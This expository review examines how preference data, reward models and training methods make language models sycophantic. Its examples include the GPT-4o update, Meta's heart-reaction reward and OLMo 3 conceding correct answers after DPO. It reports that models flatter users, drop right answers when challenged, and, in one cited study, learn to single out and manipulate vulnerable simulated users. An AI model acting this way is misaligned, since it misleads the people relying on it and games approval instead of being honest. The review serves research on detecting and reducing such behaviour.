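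Most types of sycophancy made little difference to how well the models predicted people's choices. The exception was accepting the user's framing without question. When people chose a response that did this over one that didn't, models that had not been trained on the pair were noticeably worse at predicting the choice, while models that had been trained on it did better. This suggests that the reward models had not learned a general rule favoring such responses and had to memorize the cases where people preferred them. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that preferred responses were no more likely to accept the user's framing.

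Reward models predicted people's choices well when people preferred the response that complied with a request, and poorly when they preferred a refusal. The models had also learned to favor longer responses, and had to memorize the cases where people preferred the shorter one. A short, firm reply to a challenge could therefore score lower just because it is short.

Like Movva and colleagues, Verhoeven and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to look for features they had not named in advance. In PRISM, the pairs that reward models predicted well without having seen them tended to involve long, neutral, compliant responses. The pairs the models had to memorize often had a very brief chosen response, sometimes a single word. The autoencoder used the original language model's representations of the responses, not those of the trained reward models, so it describes the kinds of pairs that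 are easy or hard to learn. The reward models had only one billion parameters, although a partial repeat with three billion gave similar results.

### What can distort a result

Researchers usually get conceding and holding replies by giving a language model two different instructions, which can change more than the claim each reply makes. An instruction to support the user may produce a warm, confident reply, while one to resist pressure may produce a cautious reply, and this difference would raise the measured cave rate. A model told to defend a falsehood may also write a less coherent reply, which would lower the rate.

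Longer replies can score higher or lower, depending on the reward model. Fein and colleagues compared correct solutions to mathematics problems with incorrect ones of about 184 words. When the correct solutions averaged 171 words, the DeBERTa model scored them higher than the incorrect ones 50 percent of the time. When the researchers expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words without changing the answers, the figure rose to 84 percent. For AllenAI's model, the same expansion lowered the figure from 81 to 56 percent. If the conceding replies in a test were longer than the others, the test would overstate how much the DeBERTa model favors conceding and understate how much AllenAI's does.

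Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to score text higher or lower when it resembles the output of particular language models. In PRISM, where 21 models wrote the responses, Verhoeven and colleagues found that which model wrote a response was among the strongest influences on what reward models memorized. If a test paired one model's concessions with another's firm replies, the cave rate would partly reflect these preferences.

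Using the same model for both replies and changing only the claim avoids most of these problems. But very short matched replies are unrealistic, since assistants rarely answer a challenge with one bare sentence. A sensible test would include both short matched replies and full replies with reasons, and report the results separately.

Mistakes in labeling can also create caving that isn't there. Suppose a reward model's true cave rate is 10 percent, but the judge mixes up the holding and conceding replies in 10 percent of pairs. The measured rate is then

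0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%,

nearly twice the true one. Mix-ups of this kind pull every rate toward 50 percent, so they exaggerate low cave rates and understate high correction rates. The risk is greatest when researchers sort replies by the instruction that produced them, without reading them, because a model told to concede sometimes holds.

Errors in the answer key also put some wrong first answers among the right ones. If 5 percent of the supposedly right answers are wrong, and the reward model has a cave rate of 10 percent and a correction rate of 80 percent, the measured cave rate will be 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 80%, or 13.5 percent. The better a reward model is at rewarding real corrections, the more this error raises its measured cave rate. Checking a few hundred pairs by hand would show how large both kinds of error are, and the researcher could then correct the rates for them.

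## How can a slight preference become a strong habit?

When one response agreed with the user more than the other, raters in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose it 59 percent of the time. Training can amplify this mild preference rather than just copy it, because it favors responses that score well, and a small advantage in score can lead to a large change in behavior. Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when this makes a model agree more with users' false claims.

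They start from the usual objective, a high average score with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training found the exact best solution, it would multiply each response's probability by a weight that grows with its score, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

new probability = starting probability × exp(β × score) / Z

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and Z is the average weight of the starting model's responses. This β is the reciprocal of the one in DPO, so a larger β means stronger optimization, and a β of 10 corresponds to 0.1 in DPO.

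Let A be 1 for a response that agrees with the user's false claim and 0 for one that corrects it. Then

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(β × score)) / Z.

Cov is the covariance over the responses the starting model would give to the prompt. It is positive when agreeing responses tend to have larger weights than correcting ones. Z is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive. If agreeing responses are also warmer, and warmth scores well, agreement will rise even if the reward model gives no credit for agreement itself.

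### From 30 percent to 76 percent

If raters choose the agreeing response 55 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model scores it log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, higher than the correcting response. Suppose the starting model agrees in 30 percent of its responses, all agreeing responses get the same score, and all correcting responses share a lower one. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.20 × β).

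With the raters' preference unchanged, a β of 1 raises the odds of agreement from 30:70 to about 37:70, so the model agrees 34 percent of the time. At a β of 5, the odds are 2.7 times as high as at the start, and agreement reaches 54 percent. At a β of 10, they are 7.4 times as high, and agreement reaches 76 percent.

The result also depends on how often the model agreed to begin with:

| Agreement at the start | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
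|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 30% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.27% | 0.7% |

A model that almost never agrees with false claims changes little, because training can only reweight responses the model already gives. If *p* is the starting rate of agreement, the covariance formula becomes

change in agreement = *p*(1 − *p*) × (average weight of agreeing responses − average weight of correcting ones) / Z.

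The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the model agrees half the time and about 0.01 when it agrees 1 percent of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification nearly vanishes when a model remains confident in its knowledge whatever the user believes. But the assistants that Sharma and colleagues challenged in 2023 gave up answers in which they had stated at least 95 percent confidence, so confidence before a challenge doesn't guarantee a low *p* after one. Even a low *p* doesn't fully prevent amplification. In the table, a model that starts at 1 percent agrees about seven times as often after strong optimization.

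The theorem holds for any trait of a response, including apologizing. About 33 percent of the replies that Alnasser and colleagues coded contained an apology, but only 1.5 percent replaced the disputed claim with a different one. If a starting model had the same rates, *p*(1 − *p*) would be about 0.22 for apologies and 0.015 for replaced claims. An equally slight preference for each would therefore increase apologies about 15 times as much, at least under weak optimization. This could partly explain why apologies are much more common than replaced claims. However, those figures come from finished assistants, and nobody has measured the two preferences.

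### When the average score is a poor guide

Under weak optimization there is a simpler rule. When β is small, exp(β × score) is close to 1 + β × score, so

change in agreement ≈ β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average score of agreeing responses − average score of correcting ones).

The difference in brackets is the reward tilt. On a single prompt, weak optimization therefore raises agreement if the tilt is positive and lowers it if the tilt is negative. In the example, the rule predicts a rise of 4.2 percentage points at a β of 1, and the exact rise is 4.4.

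Stronger optimization can turn a decrease in agreement into an increase, because the exponential gives very large weight to a few very high scores. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example, adapted here. Suppose every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing responses, 99 in 100 score 0, but one in 100 is so persuasive that it scores 5. Corrections score much higher on average (1 against 0.05), so the tilt is strongly negative. If the model initially agrees 30 percent of the time, training with a β of 0.5 lowers agreement to 22 percent, consistent with the negative tilt. Training with a β of 2 raises it to 93 percent, and nearly all of the model's responses are the persuasive kind.

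The reverse can also happen, when a few excellent corrections beat many mediocre responses that agree with the user. An audit that reports only average scores would miss both cases.

### What has to be true of the raters

The tilt comes from the raters' choices, and Shapira and colleagues identify the statistic that determines it. Only mixed pairs, with one agreeing and one correcting response, matter directly, since a choice between two agreeing responses can't favor agreement over correction. If *P* is the probability that raters choose the agreeing response in a mixed pair, the log-odds for that pair are log(*P*/(1 − *P*)). The log-odds are 0 for an even split, positive if raters lean toward agreement and negative if they lean toward correction. The average of these log-odds equals the tilt if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly and the reward model has unlimited data.

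Counting how often the agreeing response wins can give a different answer, because log-odds also reflect how lopsided each choice is. Suppose 90 percent of agreeing responses are harmless and beat a correction 60 percent of the time. The other 10 percent endorse something alarming, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, and win only 1 percent of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54 percent of all pairs. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the harmless responses and −4.60 for the alarming ones, so the average is

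0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09.

A few strong rejections have outweighed many mild approvals, and agreement has the lower average score.

In this example, the win count still predicts the outcome of moderate or strong optimization better than the average log-odds do. Agreement falls only if β is below about 0.1. With stronger optimization, the model mostly stops giving the alarming responses and gives more of the harmless ones, which score above the corrections. If it agreed 30 percent of the time at the start, it would agree 37 percent of the time at a β of 1 and 75 percent at a β of 5. An audit should therefore report the distribution of preferences as well as their average.

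Real raters may also make choices that no set of scores can reproduce. They might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the average log-odds are +0.32 but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores have a tilt of −0.07. They also prove that the tilt must be positive if the average log-odds exceed

ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities for these pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. This guarantee is demanding when the preference is slight. If the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent, average log-odds of 0.20 guarantee a positive tilt only if the average error is below 1.8 percentage points.

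An overall rate can also hide a strong preference among a minority of users. If one user in ten always chose agreement and the rest had no preference, the overall rate would be 55 percent, the same as in the first example. A reward model that could recognize those users would learn to score agreement much higher for them and no higher for anyone else. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the others. Real users may be harder to tell apart than simulated ones, but Arena visitors who seemed closed to disagreement did vote for agreement more often, so the votes contain a pattern that a model could learn.

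### Does training behave this way?

Best-of-N sampling is the easiest to test, because it needs no training. The theory is almost the same, except that a response's weight depends on its rank among the starting model's responses instead of its exact score. In the example with a gap of 0.20, the highest-scoring response agrees whenever at least one of the N does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7^N. That is 51 percent for N = 2, 76 percent for N = 4 and over 99 percent for N = 16. A gap of 0.02 would give the same figures. Real scores overlap, so the probability would grow more slowly.

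After measuring each prompt's tilt, Shapira and colleagues ran best-of-N on a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained only on example replies. As N grew, the chosen response agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative tilt.

The same reward model measured the tilt and picked the winning responses, so some match between the two was almost inevitable. The more informative result is that a tilt measured on one model's instructed responses also predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary responses. The experiment doesn't show where the tilt came from.

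The researchers also compared this Llama model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, and the second version was more sycophantic overall. This can happen even though the tilt was positive on only 30 to 40 percent of prompts, because the increases can be larger than the decreases. If agreement rose by 30 points on 35 percent of prompts and fell by 10 points on the rest, it would rise by 4 points overall. The second version was also an existing public model, so the reward used to train it may not resemble the ones whose tilt the researchers measured.

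Sharma and colleagues' results with the Claude 2 preference model are harder to summarize. They tracked three kinds of sycophancy:

- giving warmer feedback on an argument when the user says they like it
- shifting an answer toward the user's stated belief
- repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem

In one experiment, researchers drew up to 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and kept the one the preference model scored highest. The responses they kept shifted answers less often and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. In the other experiment, they measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, and found that the model gave more biased feedback and repeated more of the user's mistakes as training went on.

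So the same preference model made repeated mistakes rarer in one setting and more common in the other. The theory allows for this, because the covariance depends on the starting model as well as the scores, and the two experiments also differed in their prompts and in the strength of optimization. But nobody measured the covariance in either case, so the results don't confirm the theory. The formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas in real training a language model uses the same network for all of them, so a habit learned on one kind of prompt can spread to another.

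Another comparison by Sharma and colleagues is easier to interpret. They began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, then had the same preference model score the responses again. Best-of-N sampling with these scores consistently gave less sycophantic responses than sampling with the original scores. Without the request, therefore, the preference model must sometimes have scored a sycophantic response above a more truthful one, even where selection reduced sycophancy overall. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

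None of these three measures involves a user disputing an earlier answer. The only evidence that optimization changes how often a model concedes after a challenge comes from the "Are you sure?" conversations in Shapira and colleagues' prompts.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished rolling out in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation.

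According to that account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable responses, and that this probably made the shift larger.

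The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores agreement 0.10 lower than correction, and the feedback signal scores it 0.50 higher. The starting model again agrees 30 percent of the time, and β is 10.

| Weight on the feedback signal | Combined score gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 14% |
| 0.1 | −0.05 | 21% |
| 0.3 | +0.05 | 41% |

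The primary signal counts against agreement equally in all three rows. Increasing the weight on the feedback signal is enough to make training increase agreement instead of reducing it.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish that this happened. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI suspects that changes that had each looked beneficial alone caused the problem together. It reports no comparison between versions with and without the feedback signal, and no figures on how often users gave agreeable responses a thumbs-up.

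The case is also weak evidence about preference pairs, because a thumbs-up rates a single response without comparing it to a rejected alternative. OpenAI doesn't say what data its primary signal came from. If that signal relied partly on preference pairs, they may have helped to restrain sycophancy. The account doesn't mention apologies, or assistants withdrawing correct answers after a challenge. It supports the narrower claim that adding a reward based on users' approval can make an assistant more eager to please.

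User approval also influenced the decision to launch. In small trials called A/B tests, users seemed to like the new version. Four employees said users were more likely to come back to it daily, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. Choosing the version users like most is a kind of best-of-N sampling applied to whole models, and it can favor the same traits as the reward does.

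### A controlled comparison at Meta

Meta ran the kind of experiment that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a response with a heart emoji, which users do for about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight on the predicted heart reaction. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

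| Weight on heart reactions | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The farewells are a clear example of covariance. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Presumably few users wanted the assistant to say goodbye sooner. Yet the version with the highest weight sometimes said "bye" turn after turn, even when the user hadn't finished. The other visible change was a more cheerful tone.

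The formula predicts the direction of this change better than its size. If every "bye" had gained the same number of points, and the weights had added up as in the formula, tripling the weight would have raised the share of "bye" from 2.0 to about 14 percent, but it rose only to 2.8 percent. Farewells probably score well only in some conversations, and Han and colleagues used separate prompts for each reward, with a limited amount of training to divide among them. The 76 percent in the earlier example likewise illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

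Han and colleagues did not measure whether the model agreed with false claims more often. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), by a second Meta team, comes closer to that question. It describes 15 versions of a social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and compared the resulting bias toward flattery to the ChatGPT problem. They did not use predicted thumbs-up ratings directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, and used them only to help rank candidate responses for the training data.

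Nie and colleagues also tried to stop a habit by hiding it from the reward model. They removed every emoji from the responses before scoring them, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model imitating the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Covariance could also have contributed if the chatty text that scored well also tended to come with emojis.

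## Can a model learn to give way when no rater rewarded it?

In the OpenAI and Meta cases, the reward came from users' reactions. A model can also learn to give way from preference pairs in which nobody favored giving way. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found this in OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute published the preference pairs and a copy of the model after each stage of training, so outsiders can compare what the model learned with its training data.

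OLMo 3 7B was trained first on example replies (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then on preference pairs with DPO, and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check. Blank and colleagues tested each version on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions that all 49 models in their study answered correctly. The user then challenged the answer in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", without proposing another answer. The model caved in 12.5 percent of cases after SFT, 31.6 percent after DPO and 33.0 percent when training was finished. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the challenge, ranging from 0 to 65 percent after SFT and from 0 to 92 percent after DPO.

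The preference data seems to contain little that would teach a model to give way. Only 4 percent of the roughly 260,000 pairs contain a conversation with more than one user message. A keyword search of those, followed by a check with a language model, left 11 examples in which the user corrects a fact. In all 11, both responses did what the user asked, and the chosen one was simply a better answer.

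Blank and colleagues also checked whether the pairs reward agreement more generally. Without being told which response was chosen, Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each user had taken a stance and how far each response endorsed it. It found agreement in 5.93 percent of chosen responses and 6.41 percent of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed the user's claim, that response was the chosen one 10.6 percent of the time if the claim was false and 87.3 percent of the time if it was true.

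Those two figures add up to about 98 percent, and a bias toward agreement would push the total above 100. The comparable totals for HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment were between 111 and 129 percent, although a different model graded those datasets and counted only strong challenges as pushback. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with their own judge model. It labeled less than 1 percent of the data sycophantic, with more cases among the rejected responses than the chosen ones.

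### Two writers

Blank and colleagues trace the change to the models that wrote the responses. For about half the pairs, nobody compared the two responses. The developers had Qwen3-32B write the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B write the rejected one, assuming the larger model's answer would be better. For nearly all the rest, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from those written by a pool of 23 open models. When Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT version on one set of pairs at a time, its cave rate rose to 38 percent with the Qwen pairs but only to 21 percent with GPT-4.1's.

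On the same test, Qwen3-32B caved on 13.6 percent of questions and Qwen3-0.6B on 0.6 percent. Hardly any pair shows this difference, because hardly any pair contains a challenge. But DPO rewards whatever makes a response more typical of one writer than of the other. Let p_C(y) and p_R(y) be the probabilities that the writer of the chosen responses and the writer of the rejected ones would produce a response y. Given one response from each writer, A and B, the probability that A is the chosen one is

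P(A is the chosen one) = σ( log[p_C(A)/p_R(A)] − log[p_C(B)/p_R(B)] ).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with log(p_C/p_R) as the score. The score that best fits the labels therefore measures how much more typical a response is of the chosen writer than of the rejected one, whether or not the trait in question makes the response better.

After a challenge, Qwen3-32B concedes 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B concedes 0.6% of the time, so a concession scores log(13.6/0.6), or about 3.1. A reply that holds its position scores log(86.4/99.4), or about −0.1. Concessions score much higher even though Qwen3-32B usually keeps its answer. This may be why the trained model caves nearly three times as often as the model that wrote its chosen responses.

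The formula doesn't explain how the model learns that score from data with almost no challenges in it. Training on ordinary questions must shift the model toward Qwen3-32B's general habits, including conceding, but nobody has shown how. Fel and colleagues call the process subliminal learning, because the habit passes from one model to another through data that shows no sign of it. The cave rate rose gradually with the number of randomly chosen Qwen pairs, from 14 percent with 10,000 pairs to 27 percent with 50,000 and 33 percent with 100,000, which fits the poor results of attempts to filter the habit out of the data.

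### Swapping the writers

If the model learns the difference between two writers, changing the writers should change how often it caves. Blank and colleagues generated new responses to the same prompts with nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, and trained 15 models on different pairings. As a predictor they used

log(cave rate of the chosen writer / cave rate of the rejected writer).

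This log-ratio accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the trained models' cave rates. The most direct test kept the original Qwen responses but reversed the labels, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones. The cave rate was 35 percent with the original labels (38 percent in the paper's detailed results) and 0.6 percent with the reversed labels. The prompts and responses were identical in both runs, so the difference must come from which model's responses were labeled as chosen.

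However, the reversed labels did not produce a better assistant. The model's accuracy on all the exam questions fell from 56 percent after SFT to 39 percent, partly because many of its answers reached the length limit before naming an option. It also still gave in on 82 percent of questions when the user proposed a specific wrong answer.

Some of the individual runs suggest that the log-ratio is only part of the explanation:

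| Chosen writer (cave rate) | Rejected writer (cave rate) | Log-ratio | Trained model's cave rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 0.2 | 6.6% |

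The last two rows show the opposite of what the writers' cave rates would predict. Qwen3-14B caves slightly less than Qwen3-4B, yet using it to write the chosen responses doubled the trained model's cave rate, and using it to write the rejected ones halved the rate. In every run with Qwen or Llama writers, the cave rate rose above its SFT level when the larger model wrote the chosen responses and fell below it when the smaller one did. The model could be learning some other habit of larger models that makes it quicker to reconsider. The OLMo 2 runs suggest that size isn't the whole explanation, because the smaller OLMo 2 model caves more and the trained model's cave rate rose when that model wrote the chosen responses. But those runs used only one pair of writers, and the effect was small.

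Tülu 3 8B, an open model trained in the same three stages, allows a cleaner comparison. Its developers had a GPT model judge responses from many models, and its cave rate fell from 11.4 to 7.0 percent at the DPO stage. Blank and colleagues then kept the Tülu prompts but had Qwen3-32B write the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the cave rate to 27 percent.

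The habit also transfers through other training methods that contrast a chosen response with a rejected one. Blank and colleagues tried six (KTO, APO Down, APO Zero, IPO, ORPO and SimPO), and cave rates ended between 32 and 45 percent. The highest figure, for APO Down, is unreliable because about half of that model's second answers contained no readable choice. Fine-tuning on only the chosen responses doesn't show the model how the better writer differs from the other, and it raised the cave rate only to 21 percent, an increase less than half the size of DPO's.

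### Is the raters' taste for agreement still to blame?

Shapira and colleagues trace growing sycophancy to raters who favor agreement. Their formula for how training changes agreement also holds when no rater rewarded it, because the formula doesn't depend on where the scores come from. Concessions can score well because raters liked them or because they resemble the better writer's work.

The theory breaks down at the step from raters' choices to scores. It assumes that those choices determine the reward tilt through mixed pairs, in which one response agrees and the other corrects. OLMo 3's data contain almost no such pairs after a challenge, so the labels provide almost no direct evidence of how a concession should score. In the mixed pairs that do exist, a user has stated something false, and the agreeing response was chosen only 10.6 percent of the time (log-odds of about −2.1). A developer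 who used that figure to forecast caving would have expected it to decrease after DPO, but it increased.

This rules out a taste for agreement as the direct cause of the rise in this dataset. Human raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena did lean toward agreement, and this result doesn't cast doubt on that. The two causes could also combine. Suppose Arena voters vote only on quality, and the models that write the best answers also cave more often. The votes would then favor those models, even if every voter disliked caving. Blank and colleagues did not test this, so it remains a conjecture.

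Blank and colleagues did not examine why Qwen3-32B caves more than Qwen3-0.6B. Earlier preference training could be the reason, in which case raters did reward conceding, but in a different dataset and for a different model.

### Why studies of the same models disagree

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the same stages of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, along with a third open model, SmolLM3. They conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. One of their tests takes right answers to mathematics and medical questions and adds a series of rebuttals, from a simple objection to one backed by a citation. Their figures and those of Blank and colleagues, all in percent, are less at odds than the conclusions are:

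| Model and test | Base | SFT | DPO | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, bare challenge (Blank and colleagues) | not tested | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B, user names a wrong option (Blank and colleagues) | not tested | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, rebuttals (Yang and colleagues) | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B, bare challenge (Blank and colleagues) | not tested | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
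| Tülu 3 8B, user names a wrong option (Blank and colleagues) | not tested | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, rebuttals (Yang and colleagues) | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

In both studies, DPO lowered Tülu 3's cave rate and raised OLMo 3's, but OLMo 3's rose 19 points after a bare challenge and only 3 points after the rebuttals. This may be because OLMo 3 already caved almost every time after SFT when the user named a wrong option (second row), which left DPO little room to raise the rate. Yang and colleagues' example of a rebuttal begins "I think it's...", so their users seem to have proposed answers too. A test of that kind would miss most of the rise that Blank and colleagues found.

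Of the training stages after SFT, the last one, which uses checkable rewards instead of preference pairs, most increased OLMo 3's agreement with users' stated opinions. Agreement rose only 2.2 points at the DPO stage, then from 81.8 to 93.5 percent in the last stage. The rise after a bare challenge therefore does not explain the origin of OLMo 3's sycophancy in general.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two behaviors that studies often combine. Across 13 versions of open models, including OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, every base model shifted toward an answer that someone suggested in the prompt. Base models largely did not drop an answer after an objection that gave no reason, but every version with later training did. The first behavior therefore seems to come from pretraining and the second from the stages after it.

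They also point out that a cave rate depends on both how strongly the model favors its original answer and how much weight it gives the user's claim. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 80 percent and Sydney 10 percent, Canberra leads by log(80/10), or about 2.1. A user who suggests Sydney changes the answer only if the suggestion shifts the log ratio by at least that much. Later training tends to widen the lead, so a finished assistant can cave less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

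Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 lineages of open models through 741 checkpoints. A lineage is one model's path through training, and a checkpoint is a copy saved along the way. They wrote a verdict on a short moral story into the assistant's first reply, then had the user dispute it. In most lineages, the models gave way before any post-training. Later stages raised or lowered how much they gave way on average, typically by about 11 percentage points. OLMo 3 7B's chat version gave way less than its base model. Blank and colleagues found a rise, but they compared the DPO stage with SFT and used factual questions, so the two findings don't conflict.

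Preference training had a clearer effect on *which* stories a model gave way on. Huang and Cai measured how well the stories an earlier version gave way on predicted those the finished model gave way on, after accounting for the earlier version's behavior without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from the DPO version removed 85 percent of the remaining error, compared with 19 percent for the best comparison model built from the same base. Preference training can thus change which questions a model gives way on while leaving the average almost unchanged.

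Yang and colleagues found some evidence against the claim that the pairs are neutral. They identified a direction in each model's internal activity that separates answers that agree with a user from answers that disagree, then measured how far training examples pointed along it. In all three model families, chosen responses pointed further toward agreement than rejected ones. The pairs may therefore favor agreement in a way that a judge reading the text doesn't notice. Alternatively, the direction may partly track a pleasant tone, since the datasets that scored highest on it contained many words like "glad" and "fun".

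It is unclear how far the transfer effect extends. Blank and colleagues trained only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Fel and colleagues also saw caving rise at the DPO stage in OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, though it rose less in the 32B model. The questions were easy, since all 49 models had to get them right, and the second answer was a single letter. In *Room to Reconsider*, letting models reason before answering made a large difference, so caving rates might differ in ordinary replies.

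The single letter also leaves no room for an apology, so the experiments show that concessions can transfer but not whether apologies can. They also don't include a correction rate, so a model that learned to rethink its answer after any objection would look the same as one that learned to give in.

### Judges with a rubric

When an AI model compares or scores the responses, its instructions may also be a source of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether an AI judge told to reward a pleasant-sounding value would end up rewarding agreement.

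The researchers began with 3,602 labels from a catalog of values that appear in real conversations with AI. Claude 4 Sonnet rated how likely each value was to make a judge favor sycophancy. For 200 of the riskiest and most common values, it then predicted which of two responses a judge devoted to that value would prefer in 20 test scenarios. The researchers picked 20 distinct values from the highest-scoring ones, including supportiveness, empathy, courtesy and social harmony.

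Claude Opus wrote a grading rubric for each value. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but many of the rubrics amount to instructions to agree. The supportiveness rubric rewards responses that "validate their views" and penalizes those that challenge the user's position. The social harmony rubric rewards avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that suppressed it and rewarded its opposite, usually accuracy or candor.

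The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B separately on each of the 40 rubrics, and once on a neutral one. For every prompt, the model wrote eight responses and the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each from 1 to 5. Training made a response more or less likely according to

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a slight preference into a strong signal. If seven responses score 4 and one scores 5, the 5 is about two and a half standard deviations above the average, just as it would be if the others had scored 1.

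After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately with users in 39.88 percent of test cases under the rubrics that emphasized a value and 36.93 percent under those that suppressed it, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The overall difference had been 1.66 points at step 500 and was still growing when training ended. Under the neutral rubric the rate was 37.89 percent, so emphasizing a value raised the rate by about 2 points and suppressing it lowered the rate by about 1 point.

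That effect is modest for rubrics that call for agreement so bluntly, and the model already agreed inappropriately more than a third of the time. Each test case was also a single message in which a user makes a claim, so the results don't show whether such a judge would teach an assistant to abandon an answer when challenged.

The researchers selected the values for this effect, so the 2.95 points don't estimate what AI judges do in general. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, emphasizing self-expression or awareness of context increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasizing clinical precision, intellectual objectivity or realistic expectations reduced it. The rubric for clinical precision penalizes "reassuring generalities", and the one for data responsibility, which also reduced agreement, rewards correcting factual errors. A developer can look for this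 kind of wording before training starts more easily than for a habit spread across 125,000 ordinary-looking pairs.

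## Does changing the preference data work?

A developer whose assistant concedes too easily could delete some preference pairs, reverse some labels, add new examples or collect the data differently. Researchers have tried or proposed each of these changes, but they have rarely tested how the resulting models reply when challenged.

| Change to the data | Status | Tested on replies to a challenge? |
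|---|---|---|
| Delete suspect pairs | Tested | Yes, cave rate only |
| Reverse bad labels | Tested on refusals | No |
| Give right and wrong users equal weight | Proposed | No |
| Add pairs that penalize flattery | Tested on reward models | No |
| Add examples where the user's opinion is irrelevant | Tested | Yes, but only with mistaken users |
| Add disputes with both right and wrong users | Tested | Yes, cave and correction rates |
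| Choose different raters | Proposed | No |
| Match the models that write the responses | Partly tested | Yes, cave rate only |

### Deleting pairs

OLMo 3 7B caved more after DPO even though its preference pairs contained almost no challenges. Blank and colleagues tried two methods of finding and removing the pairs responsible.

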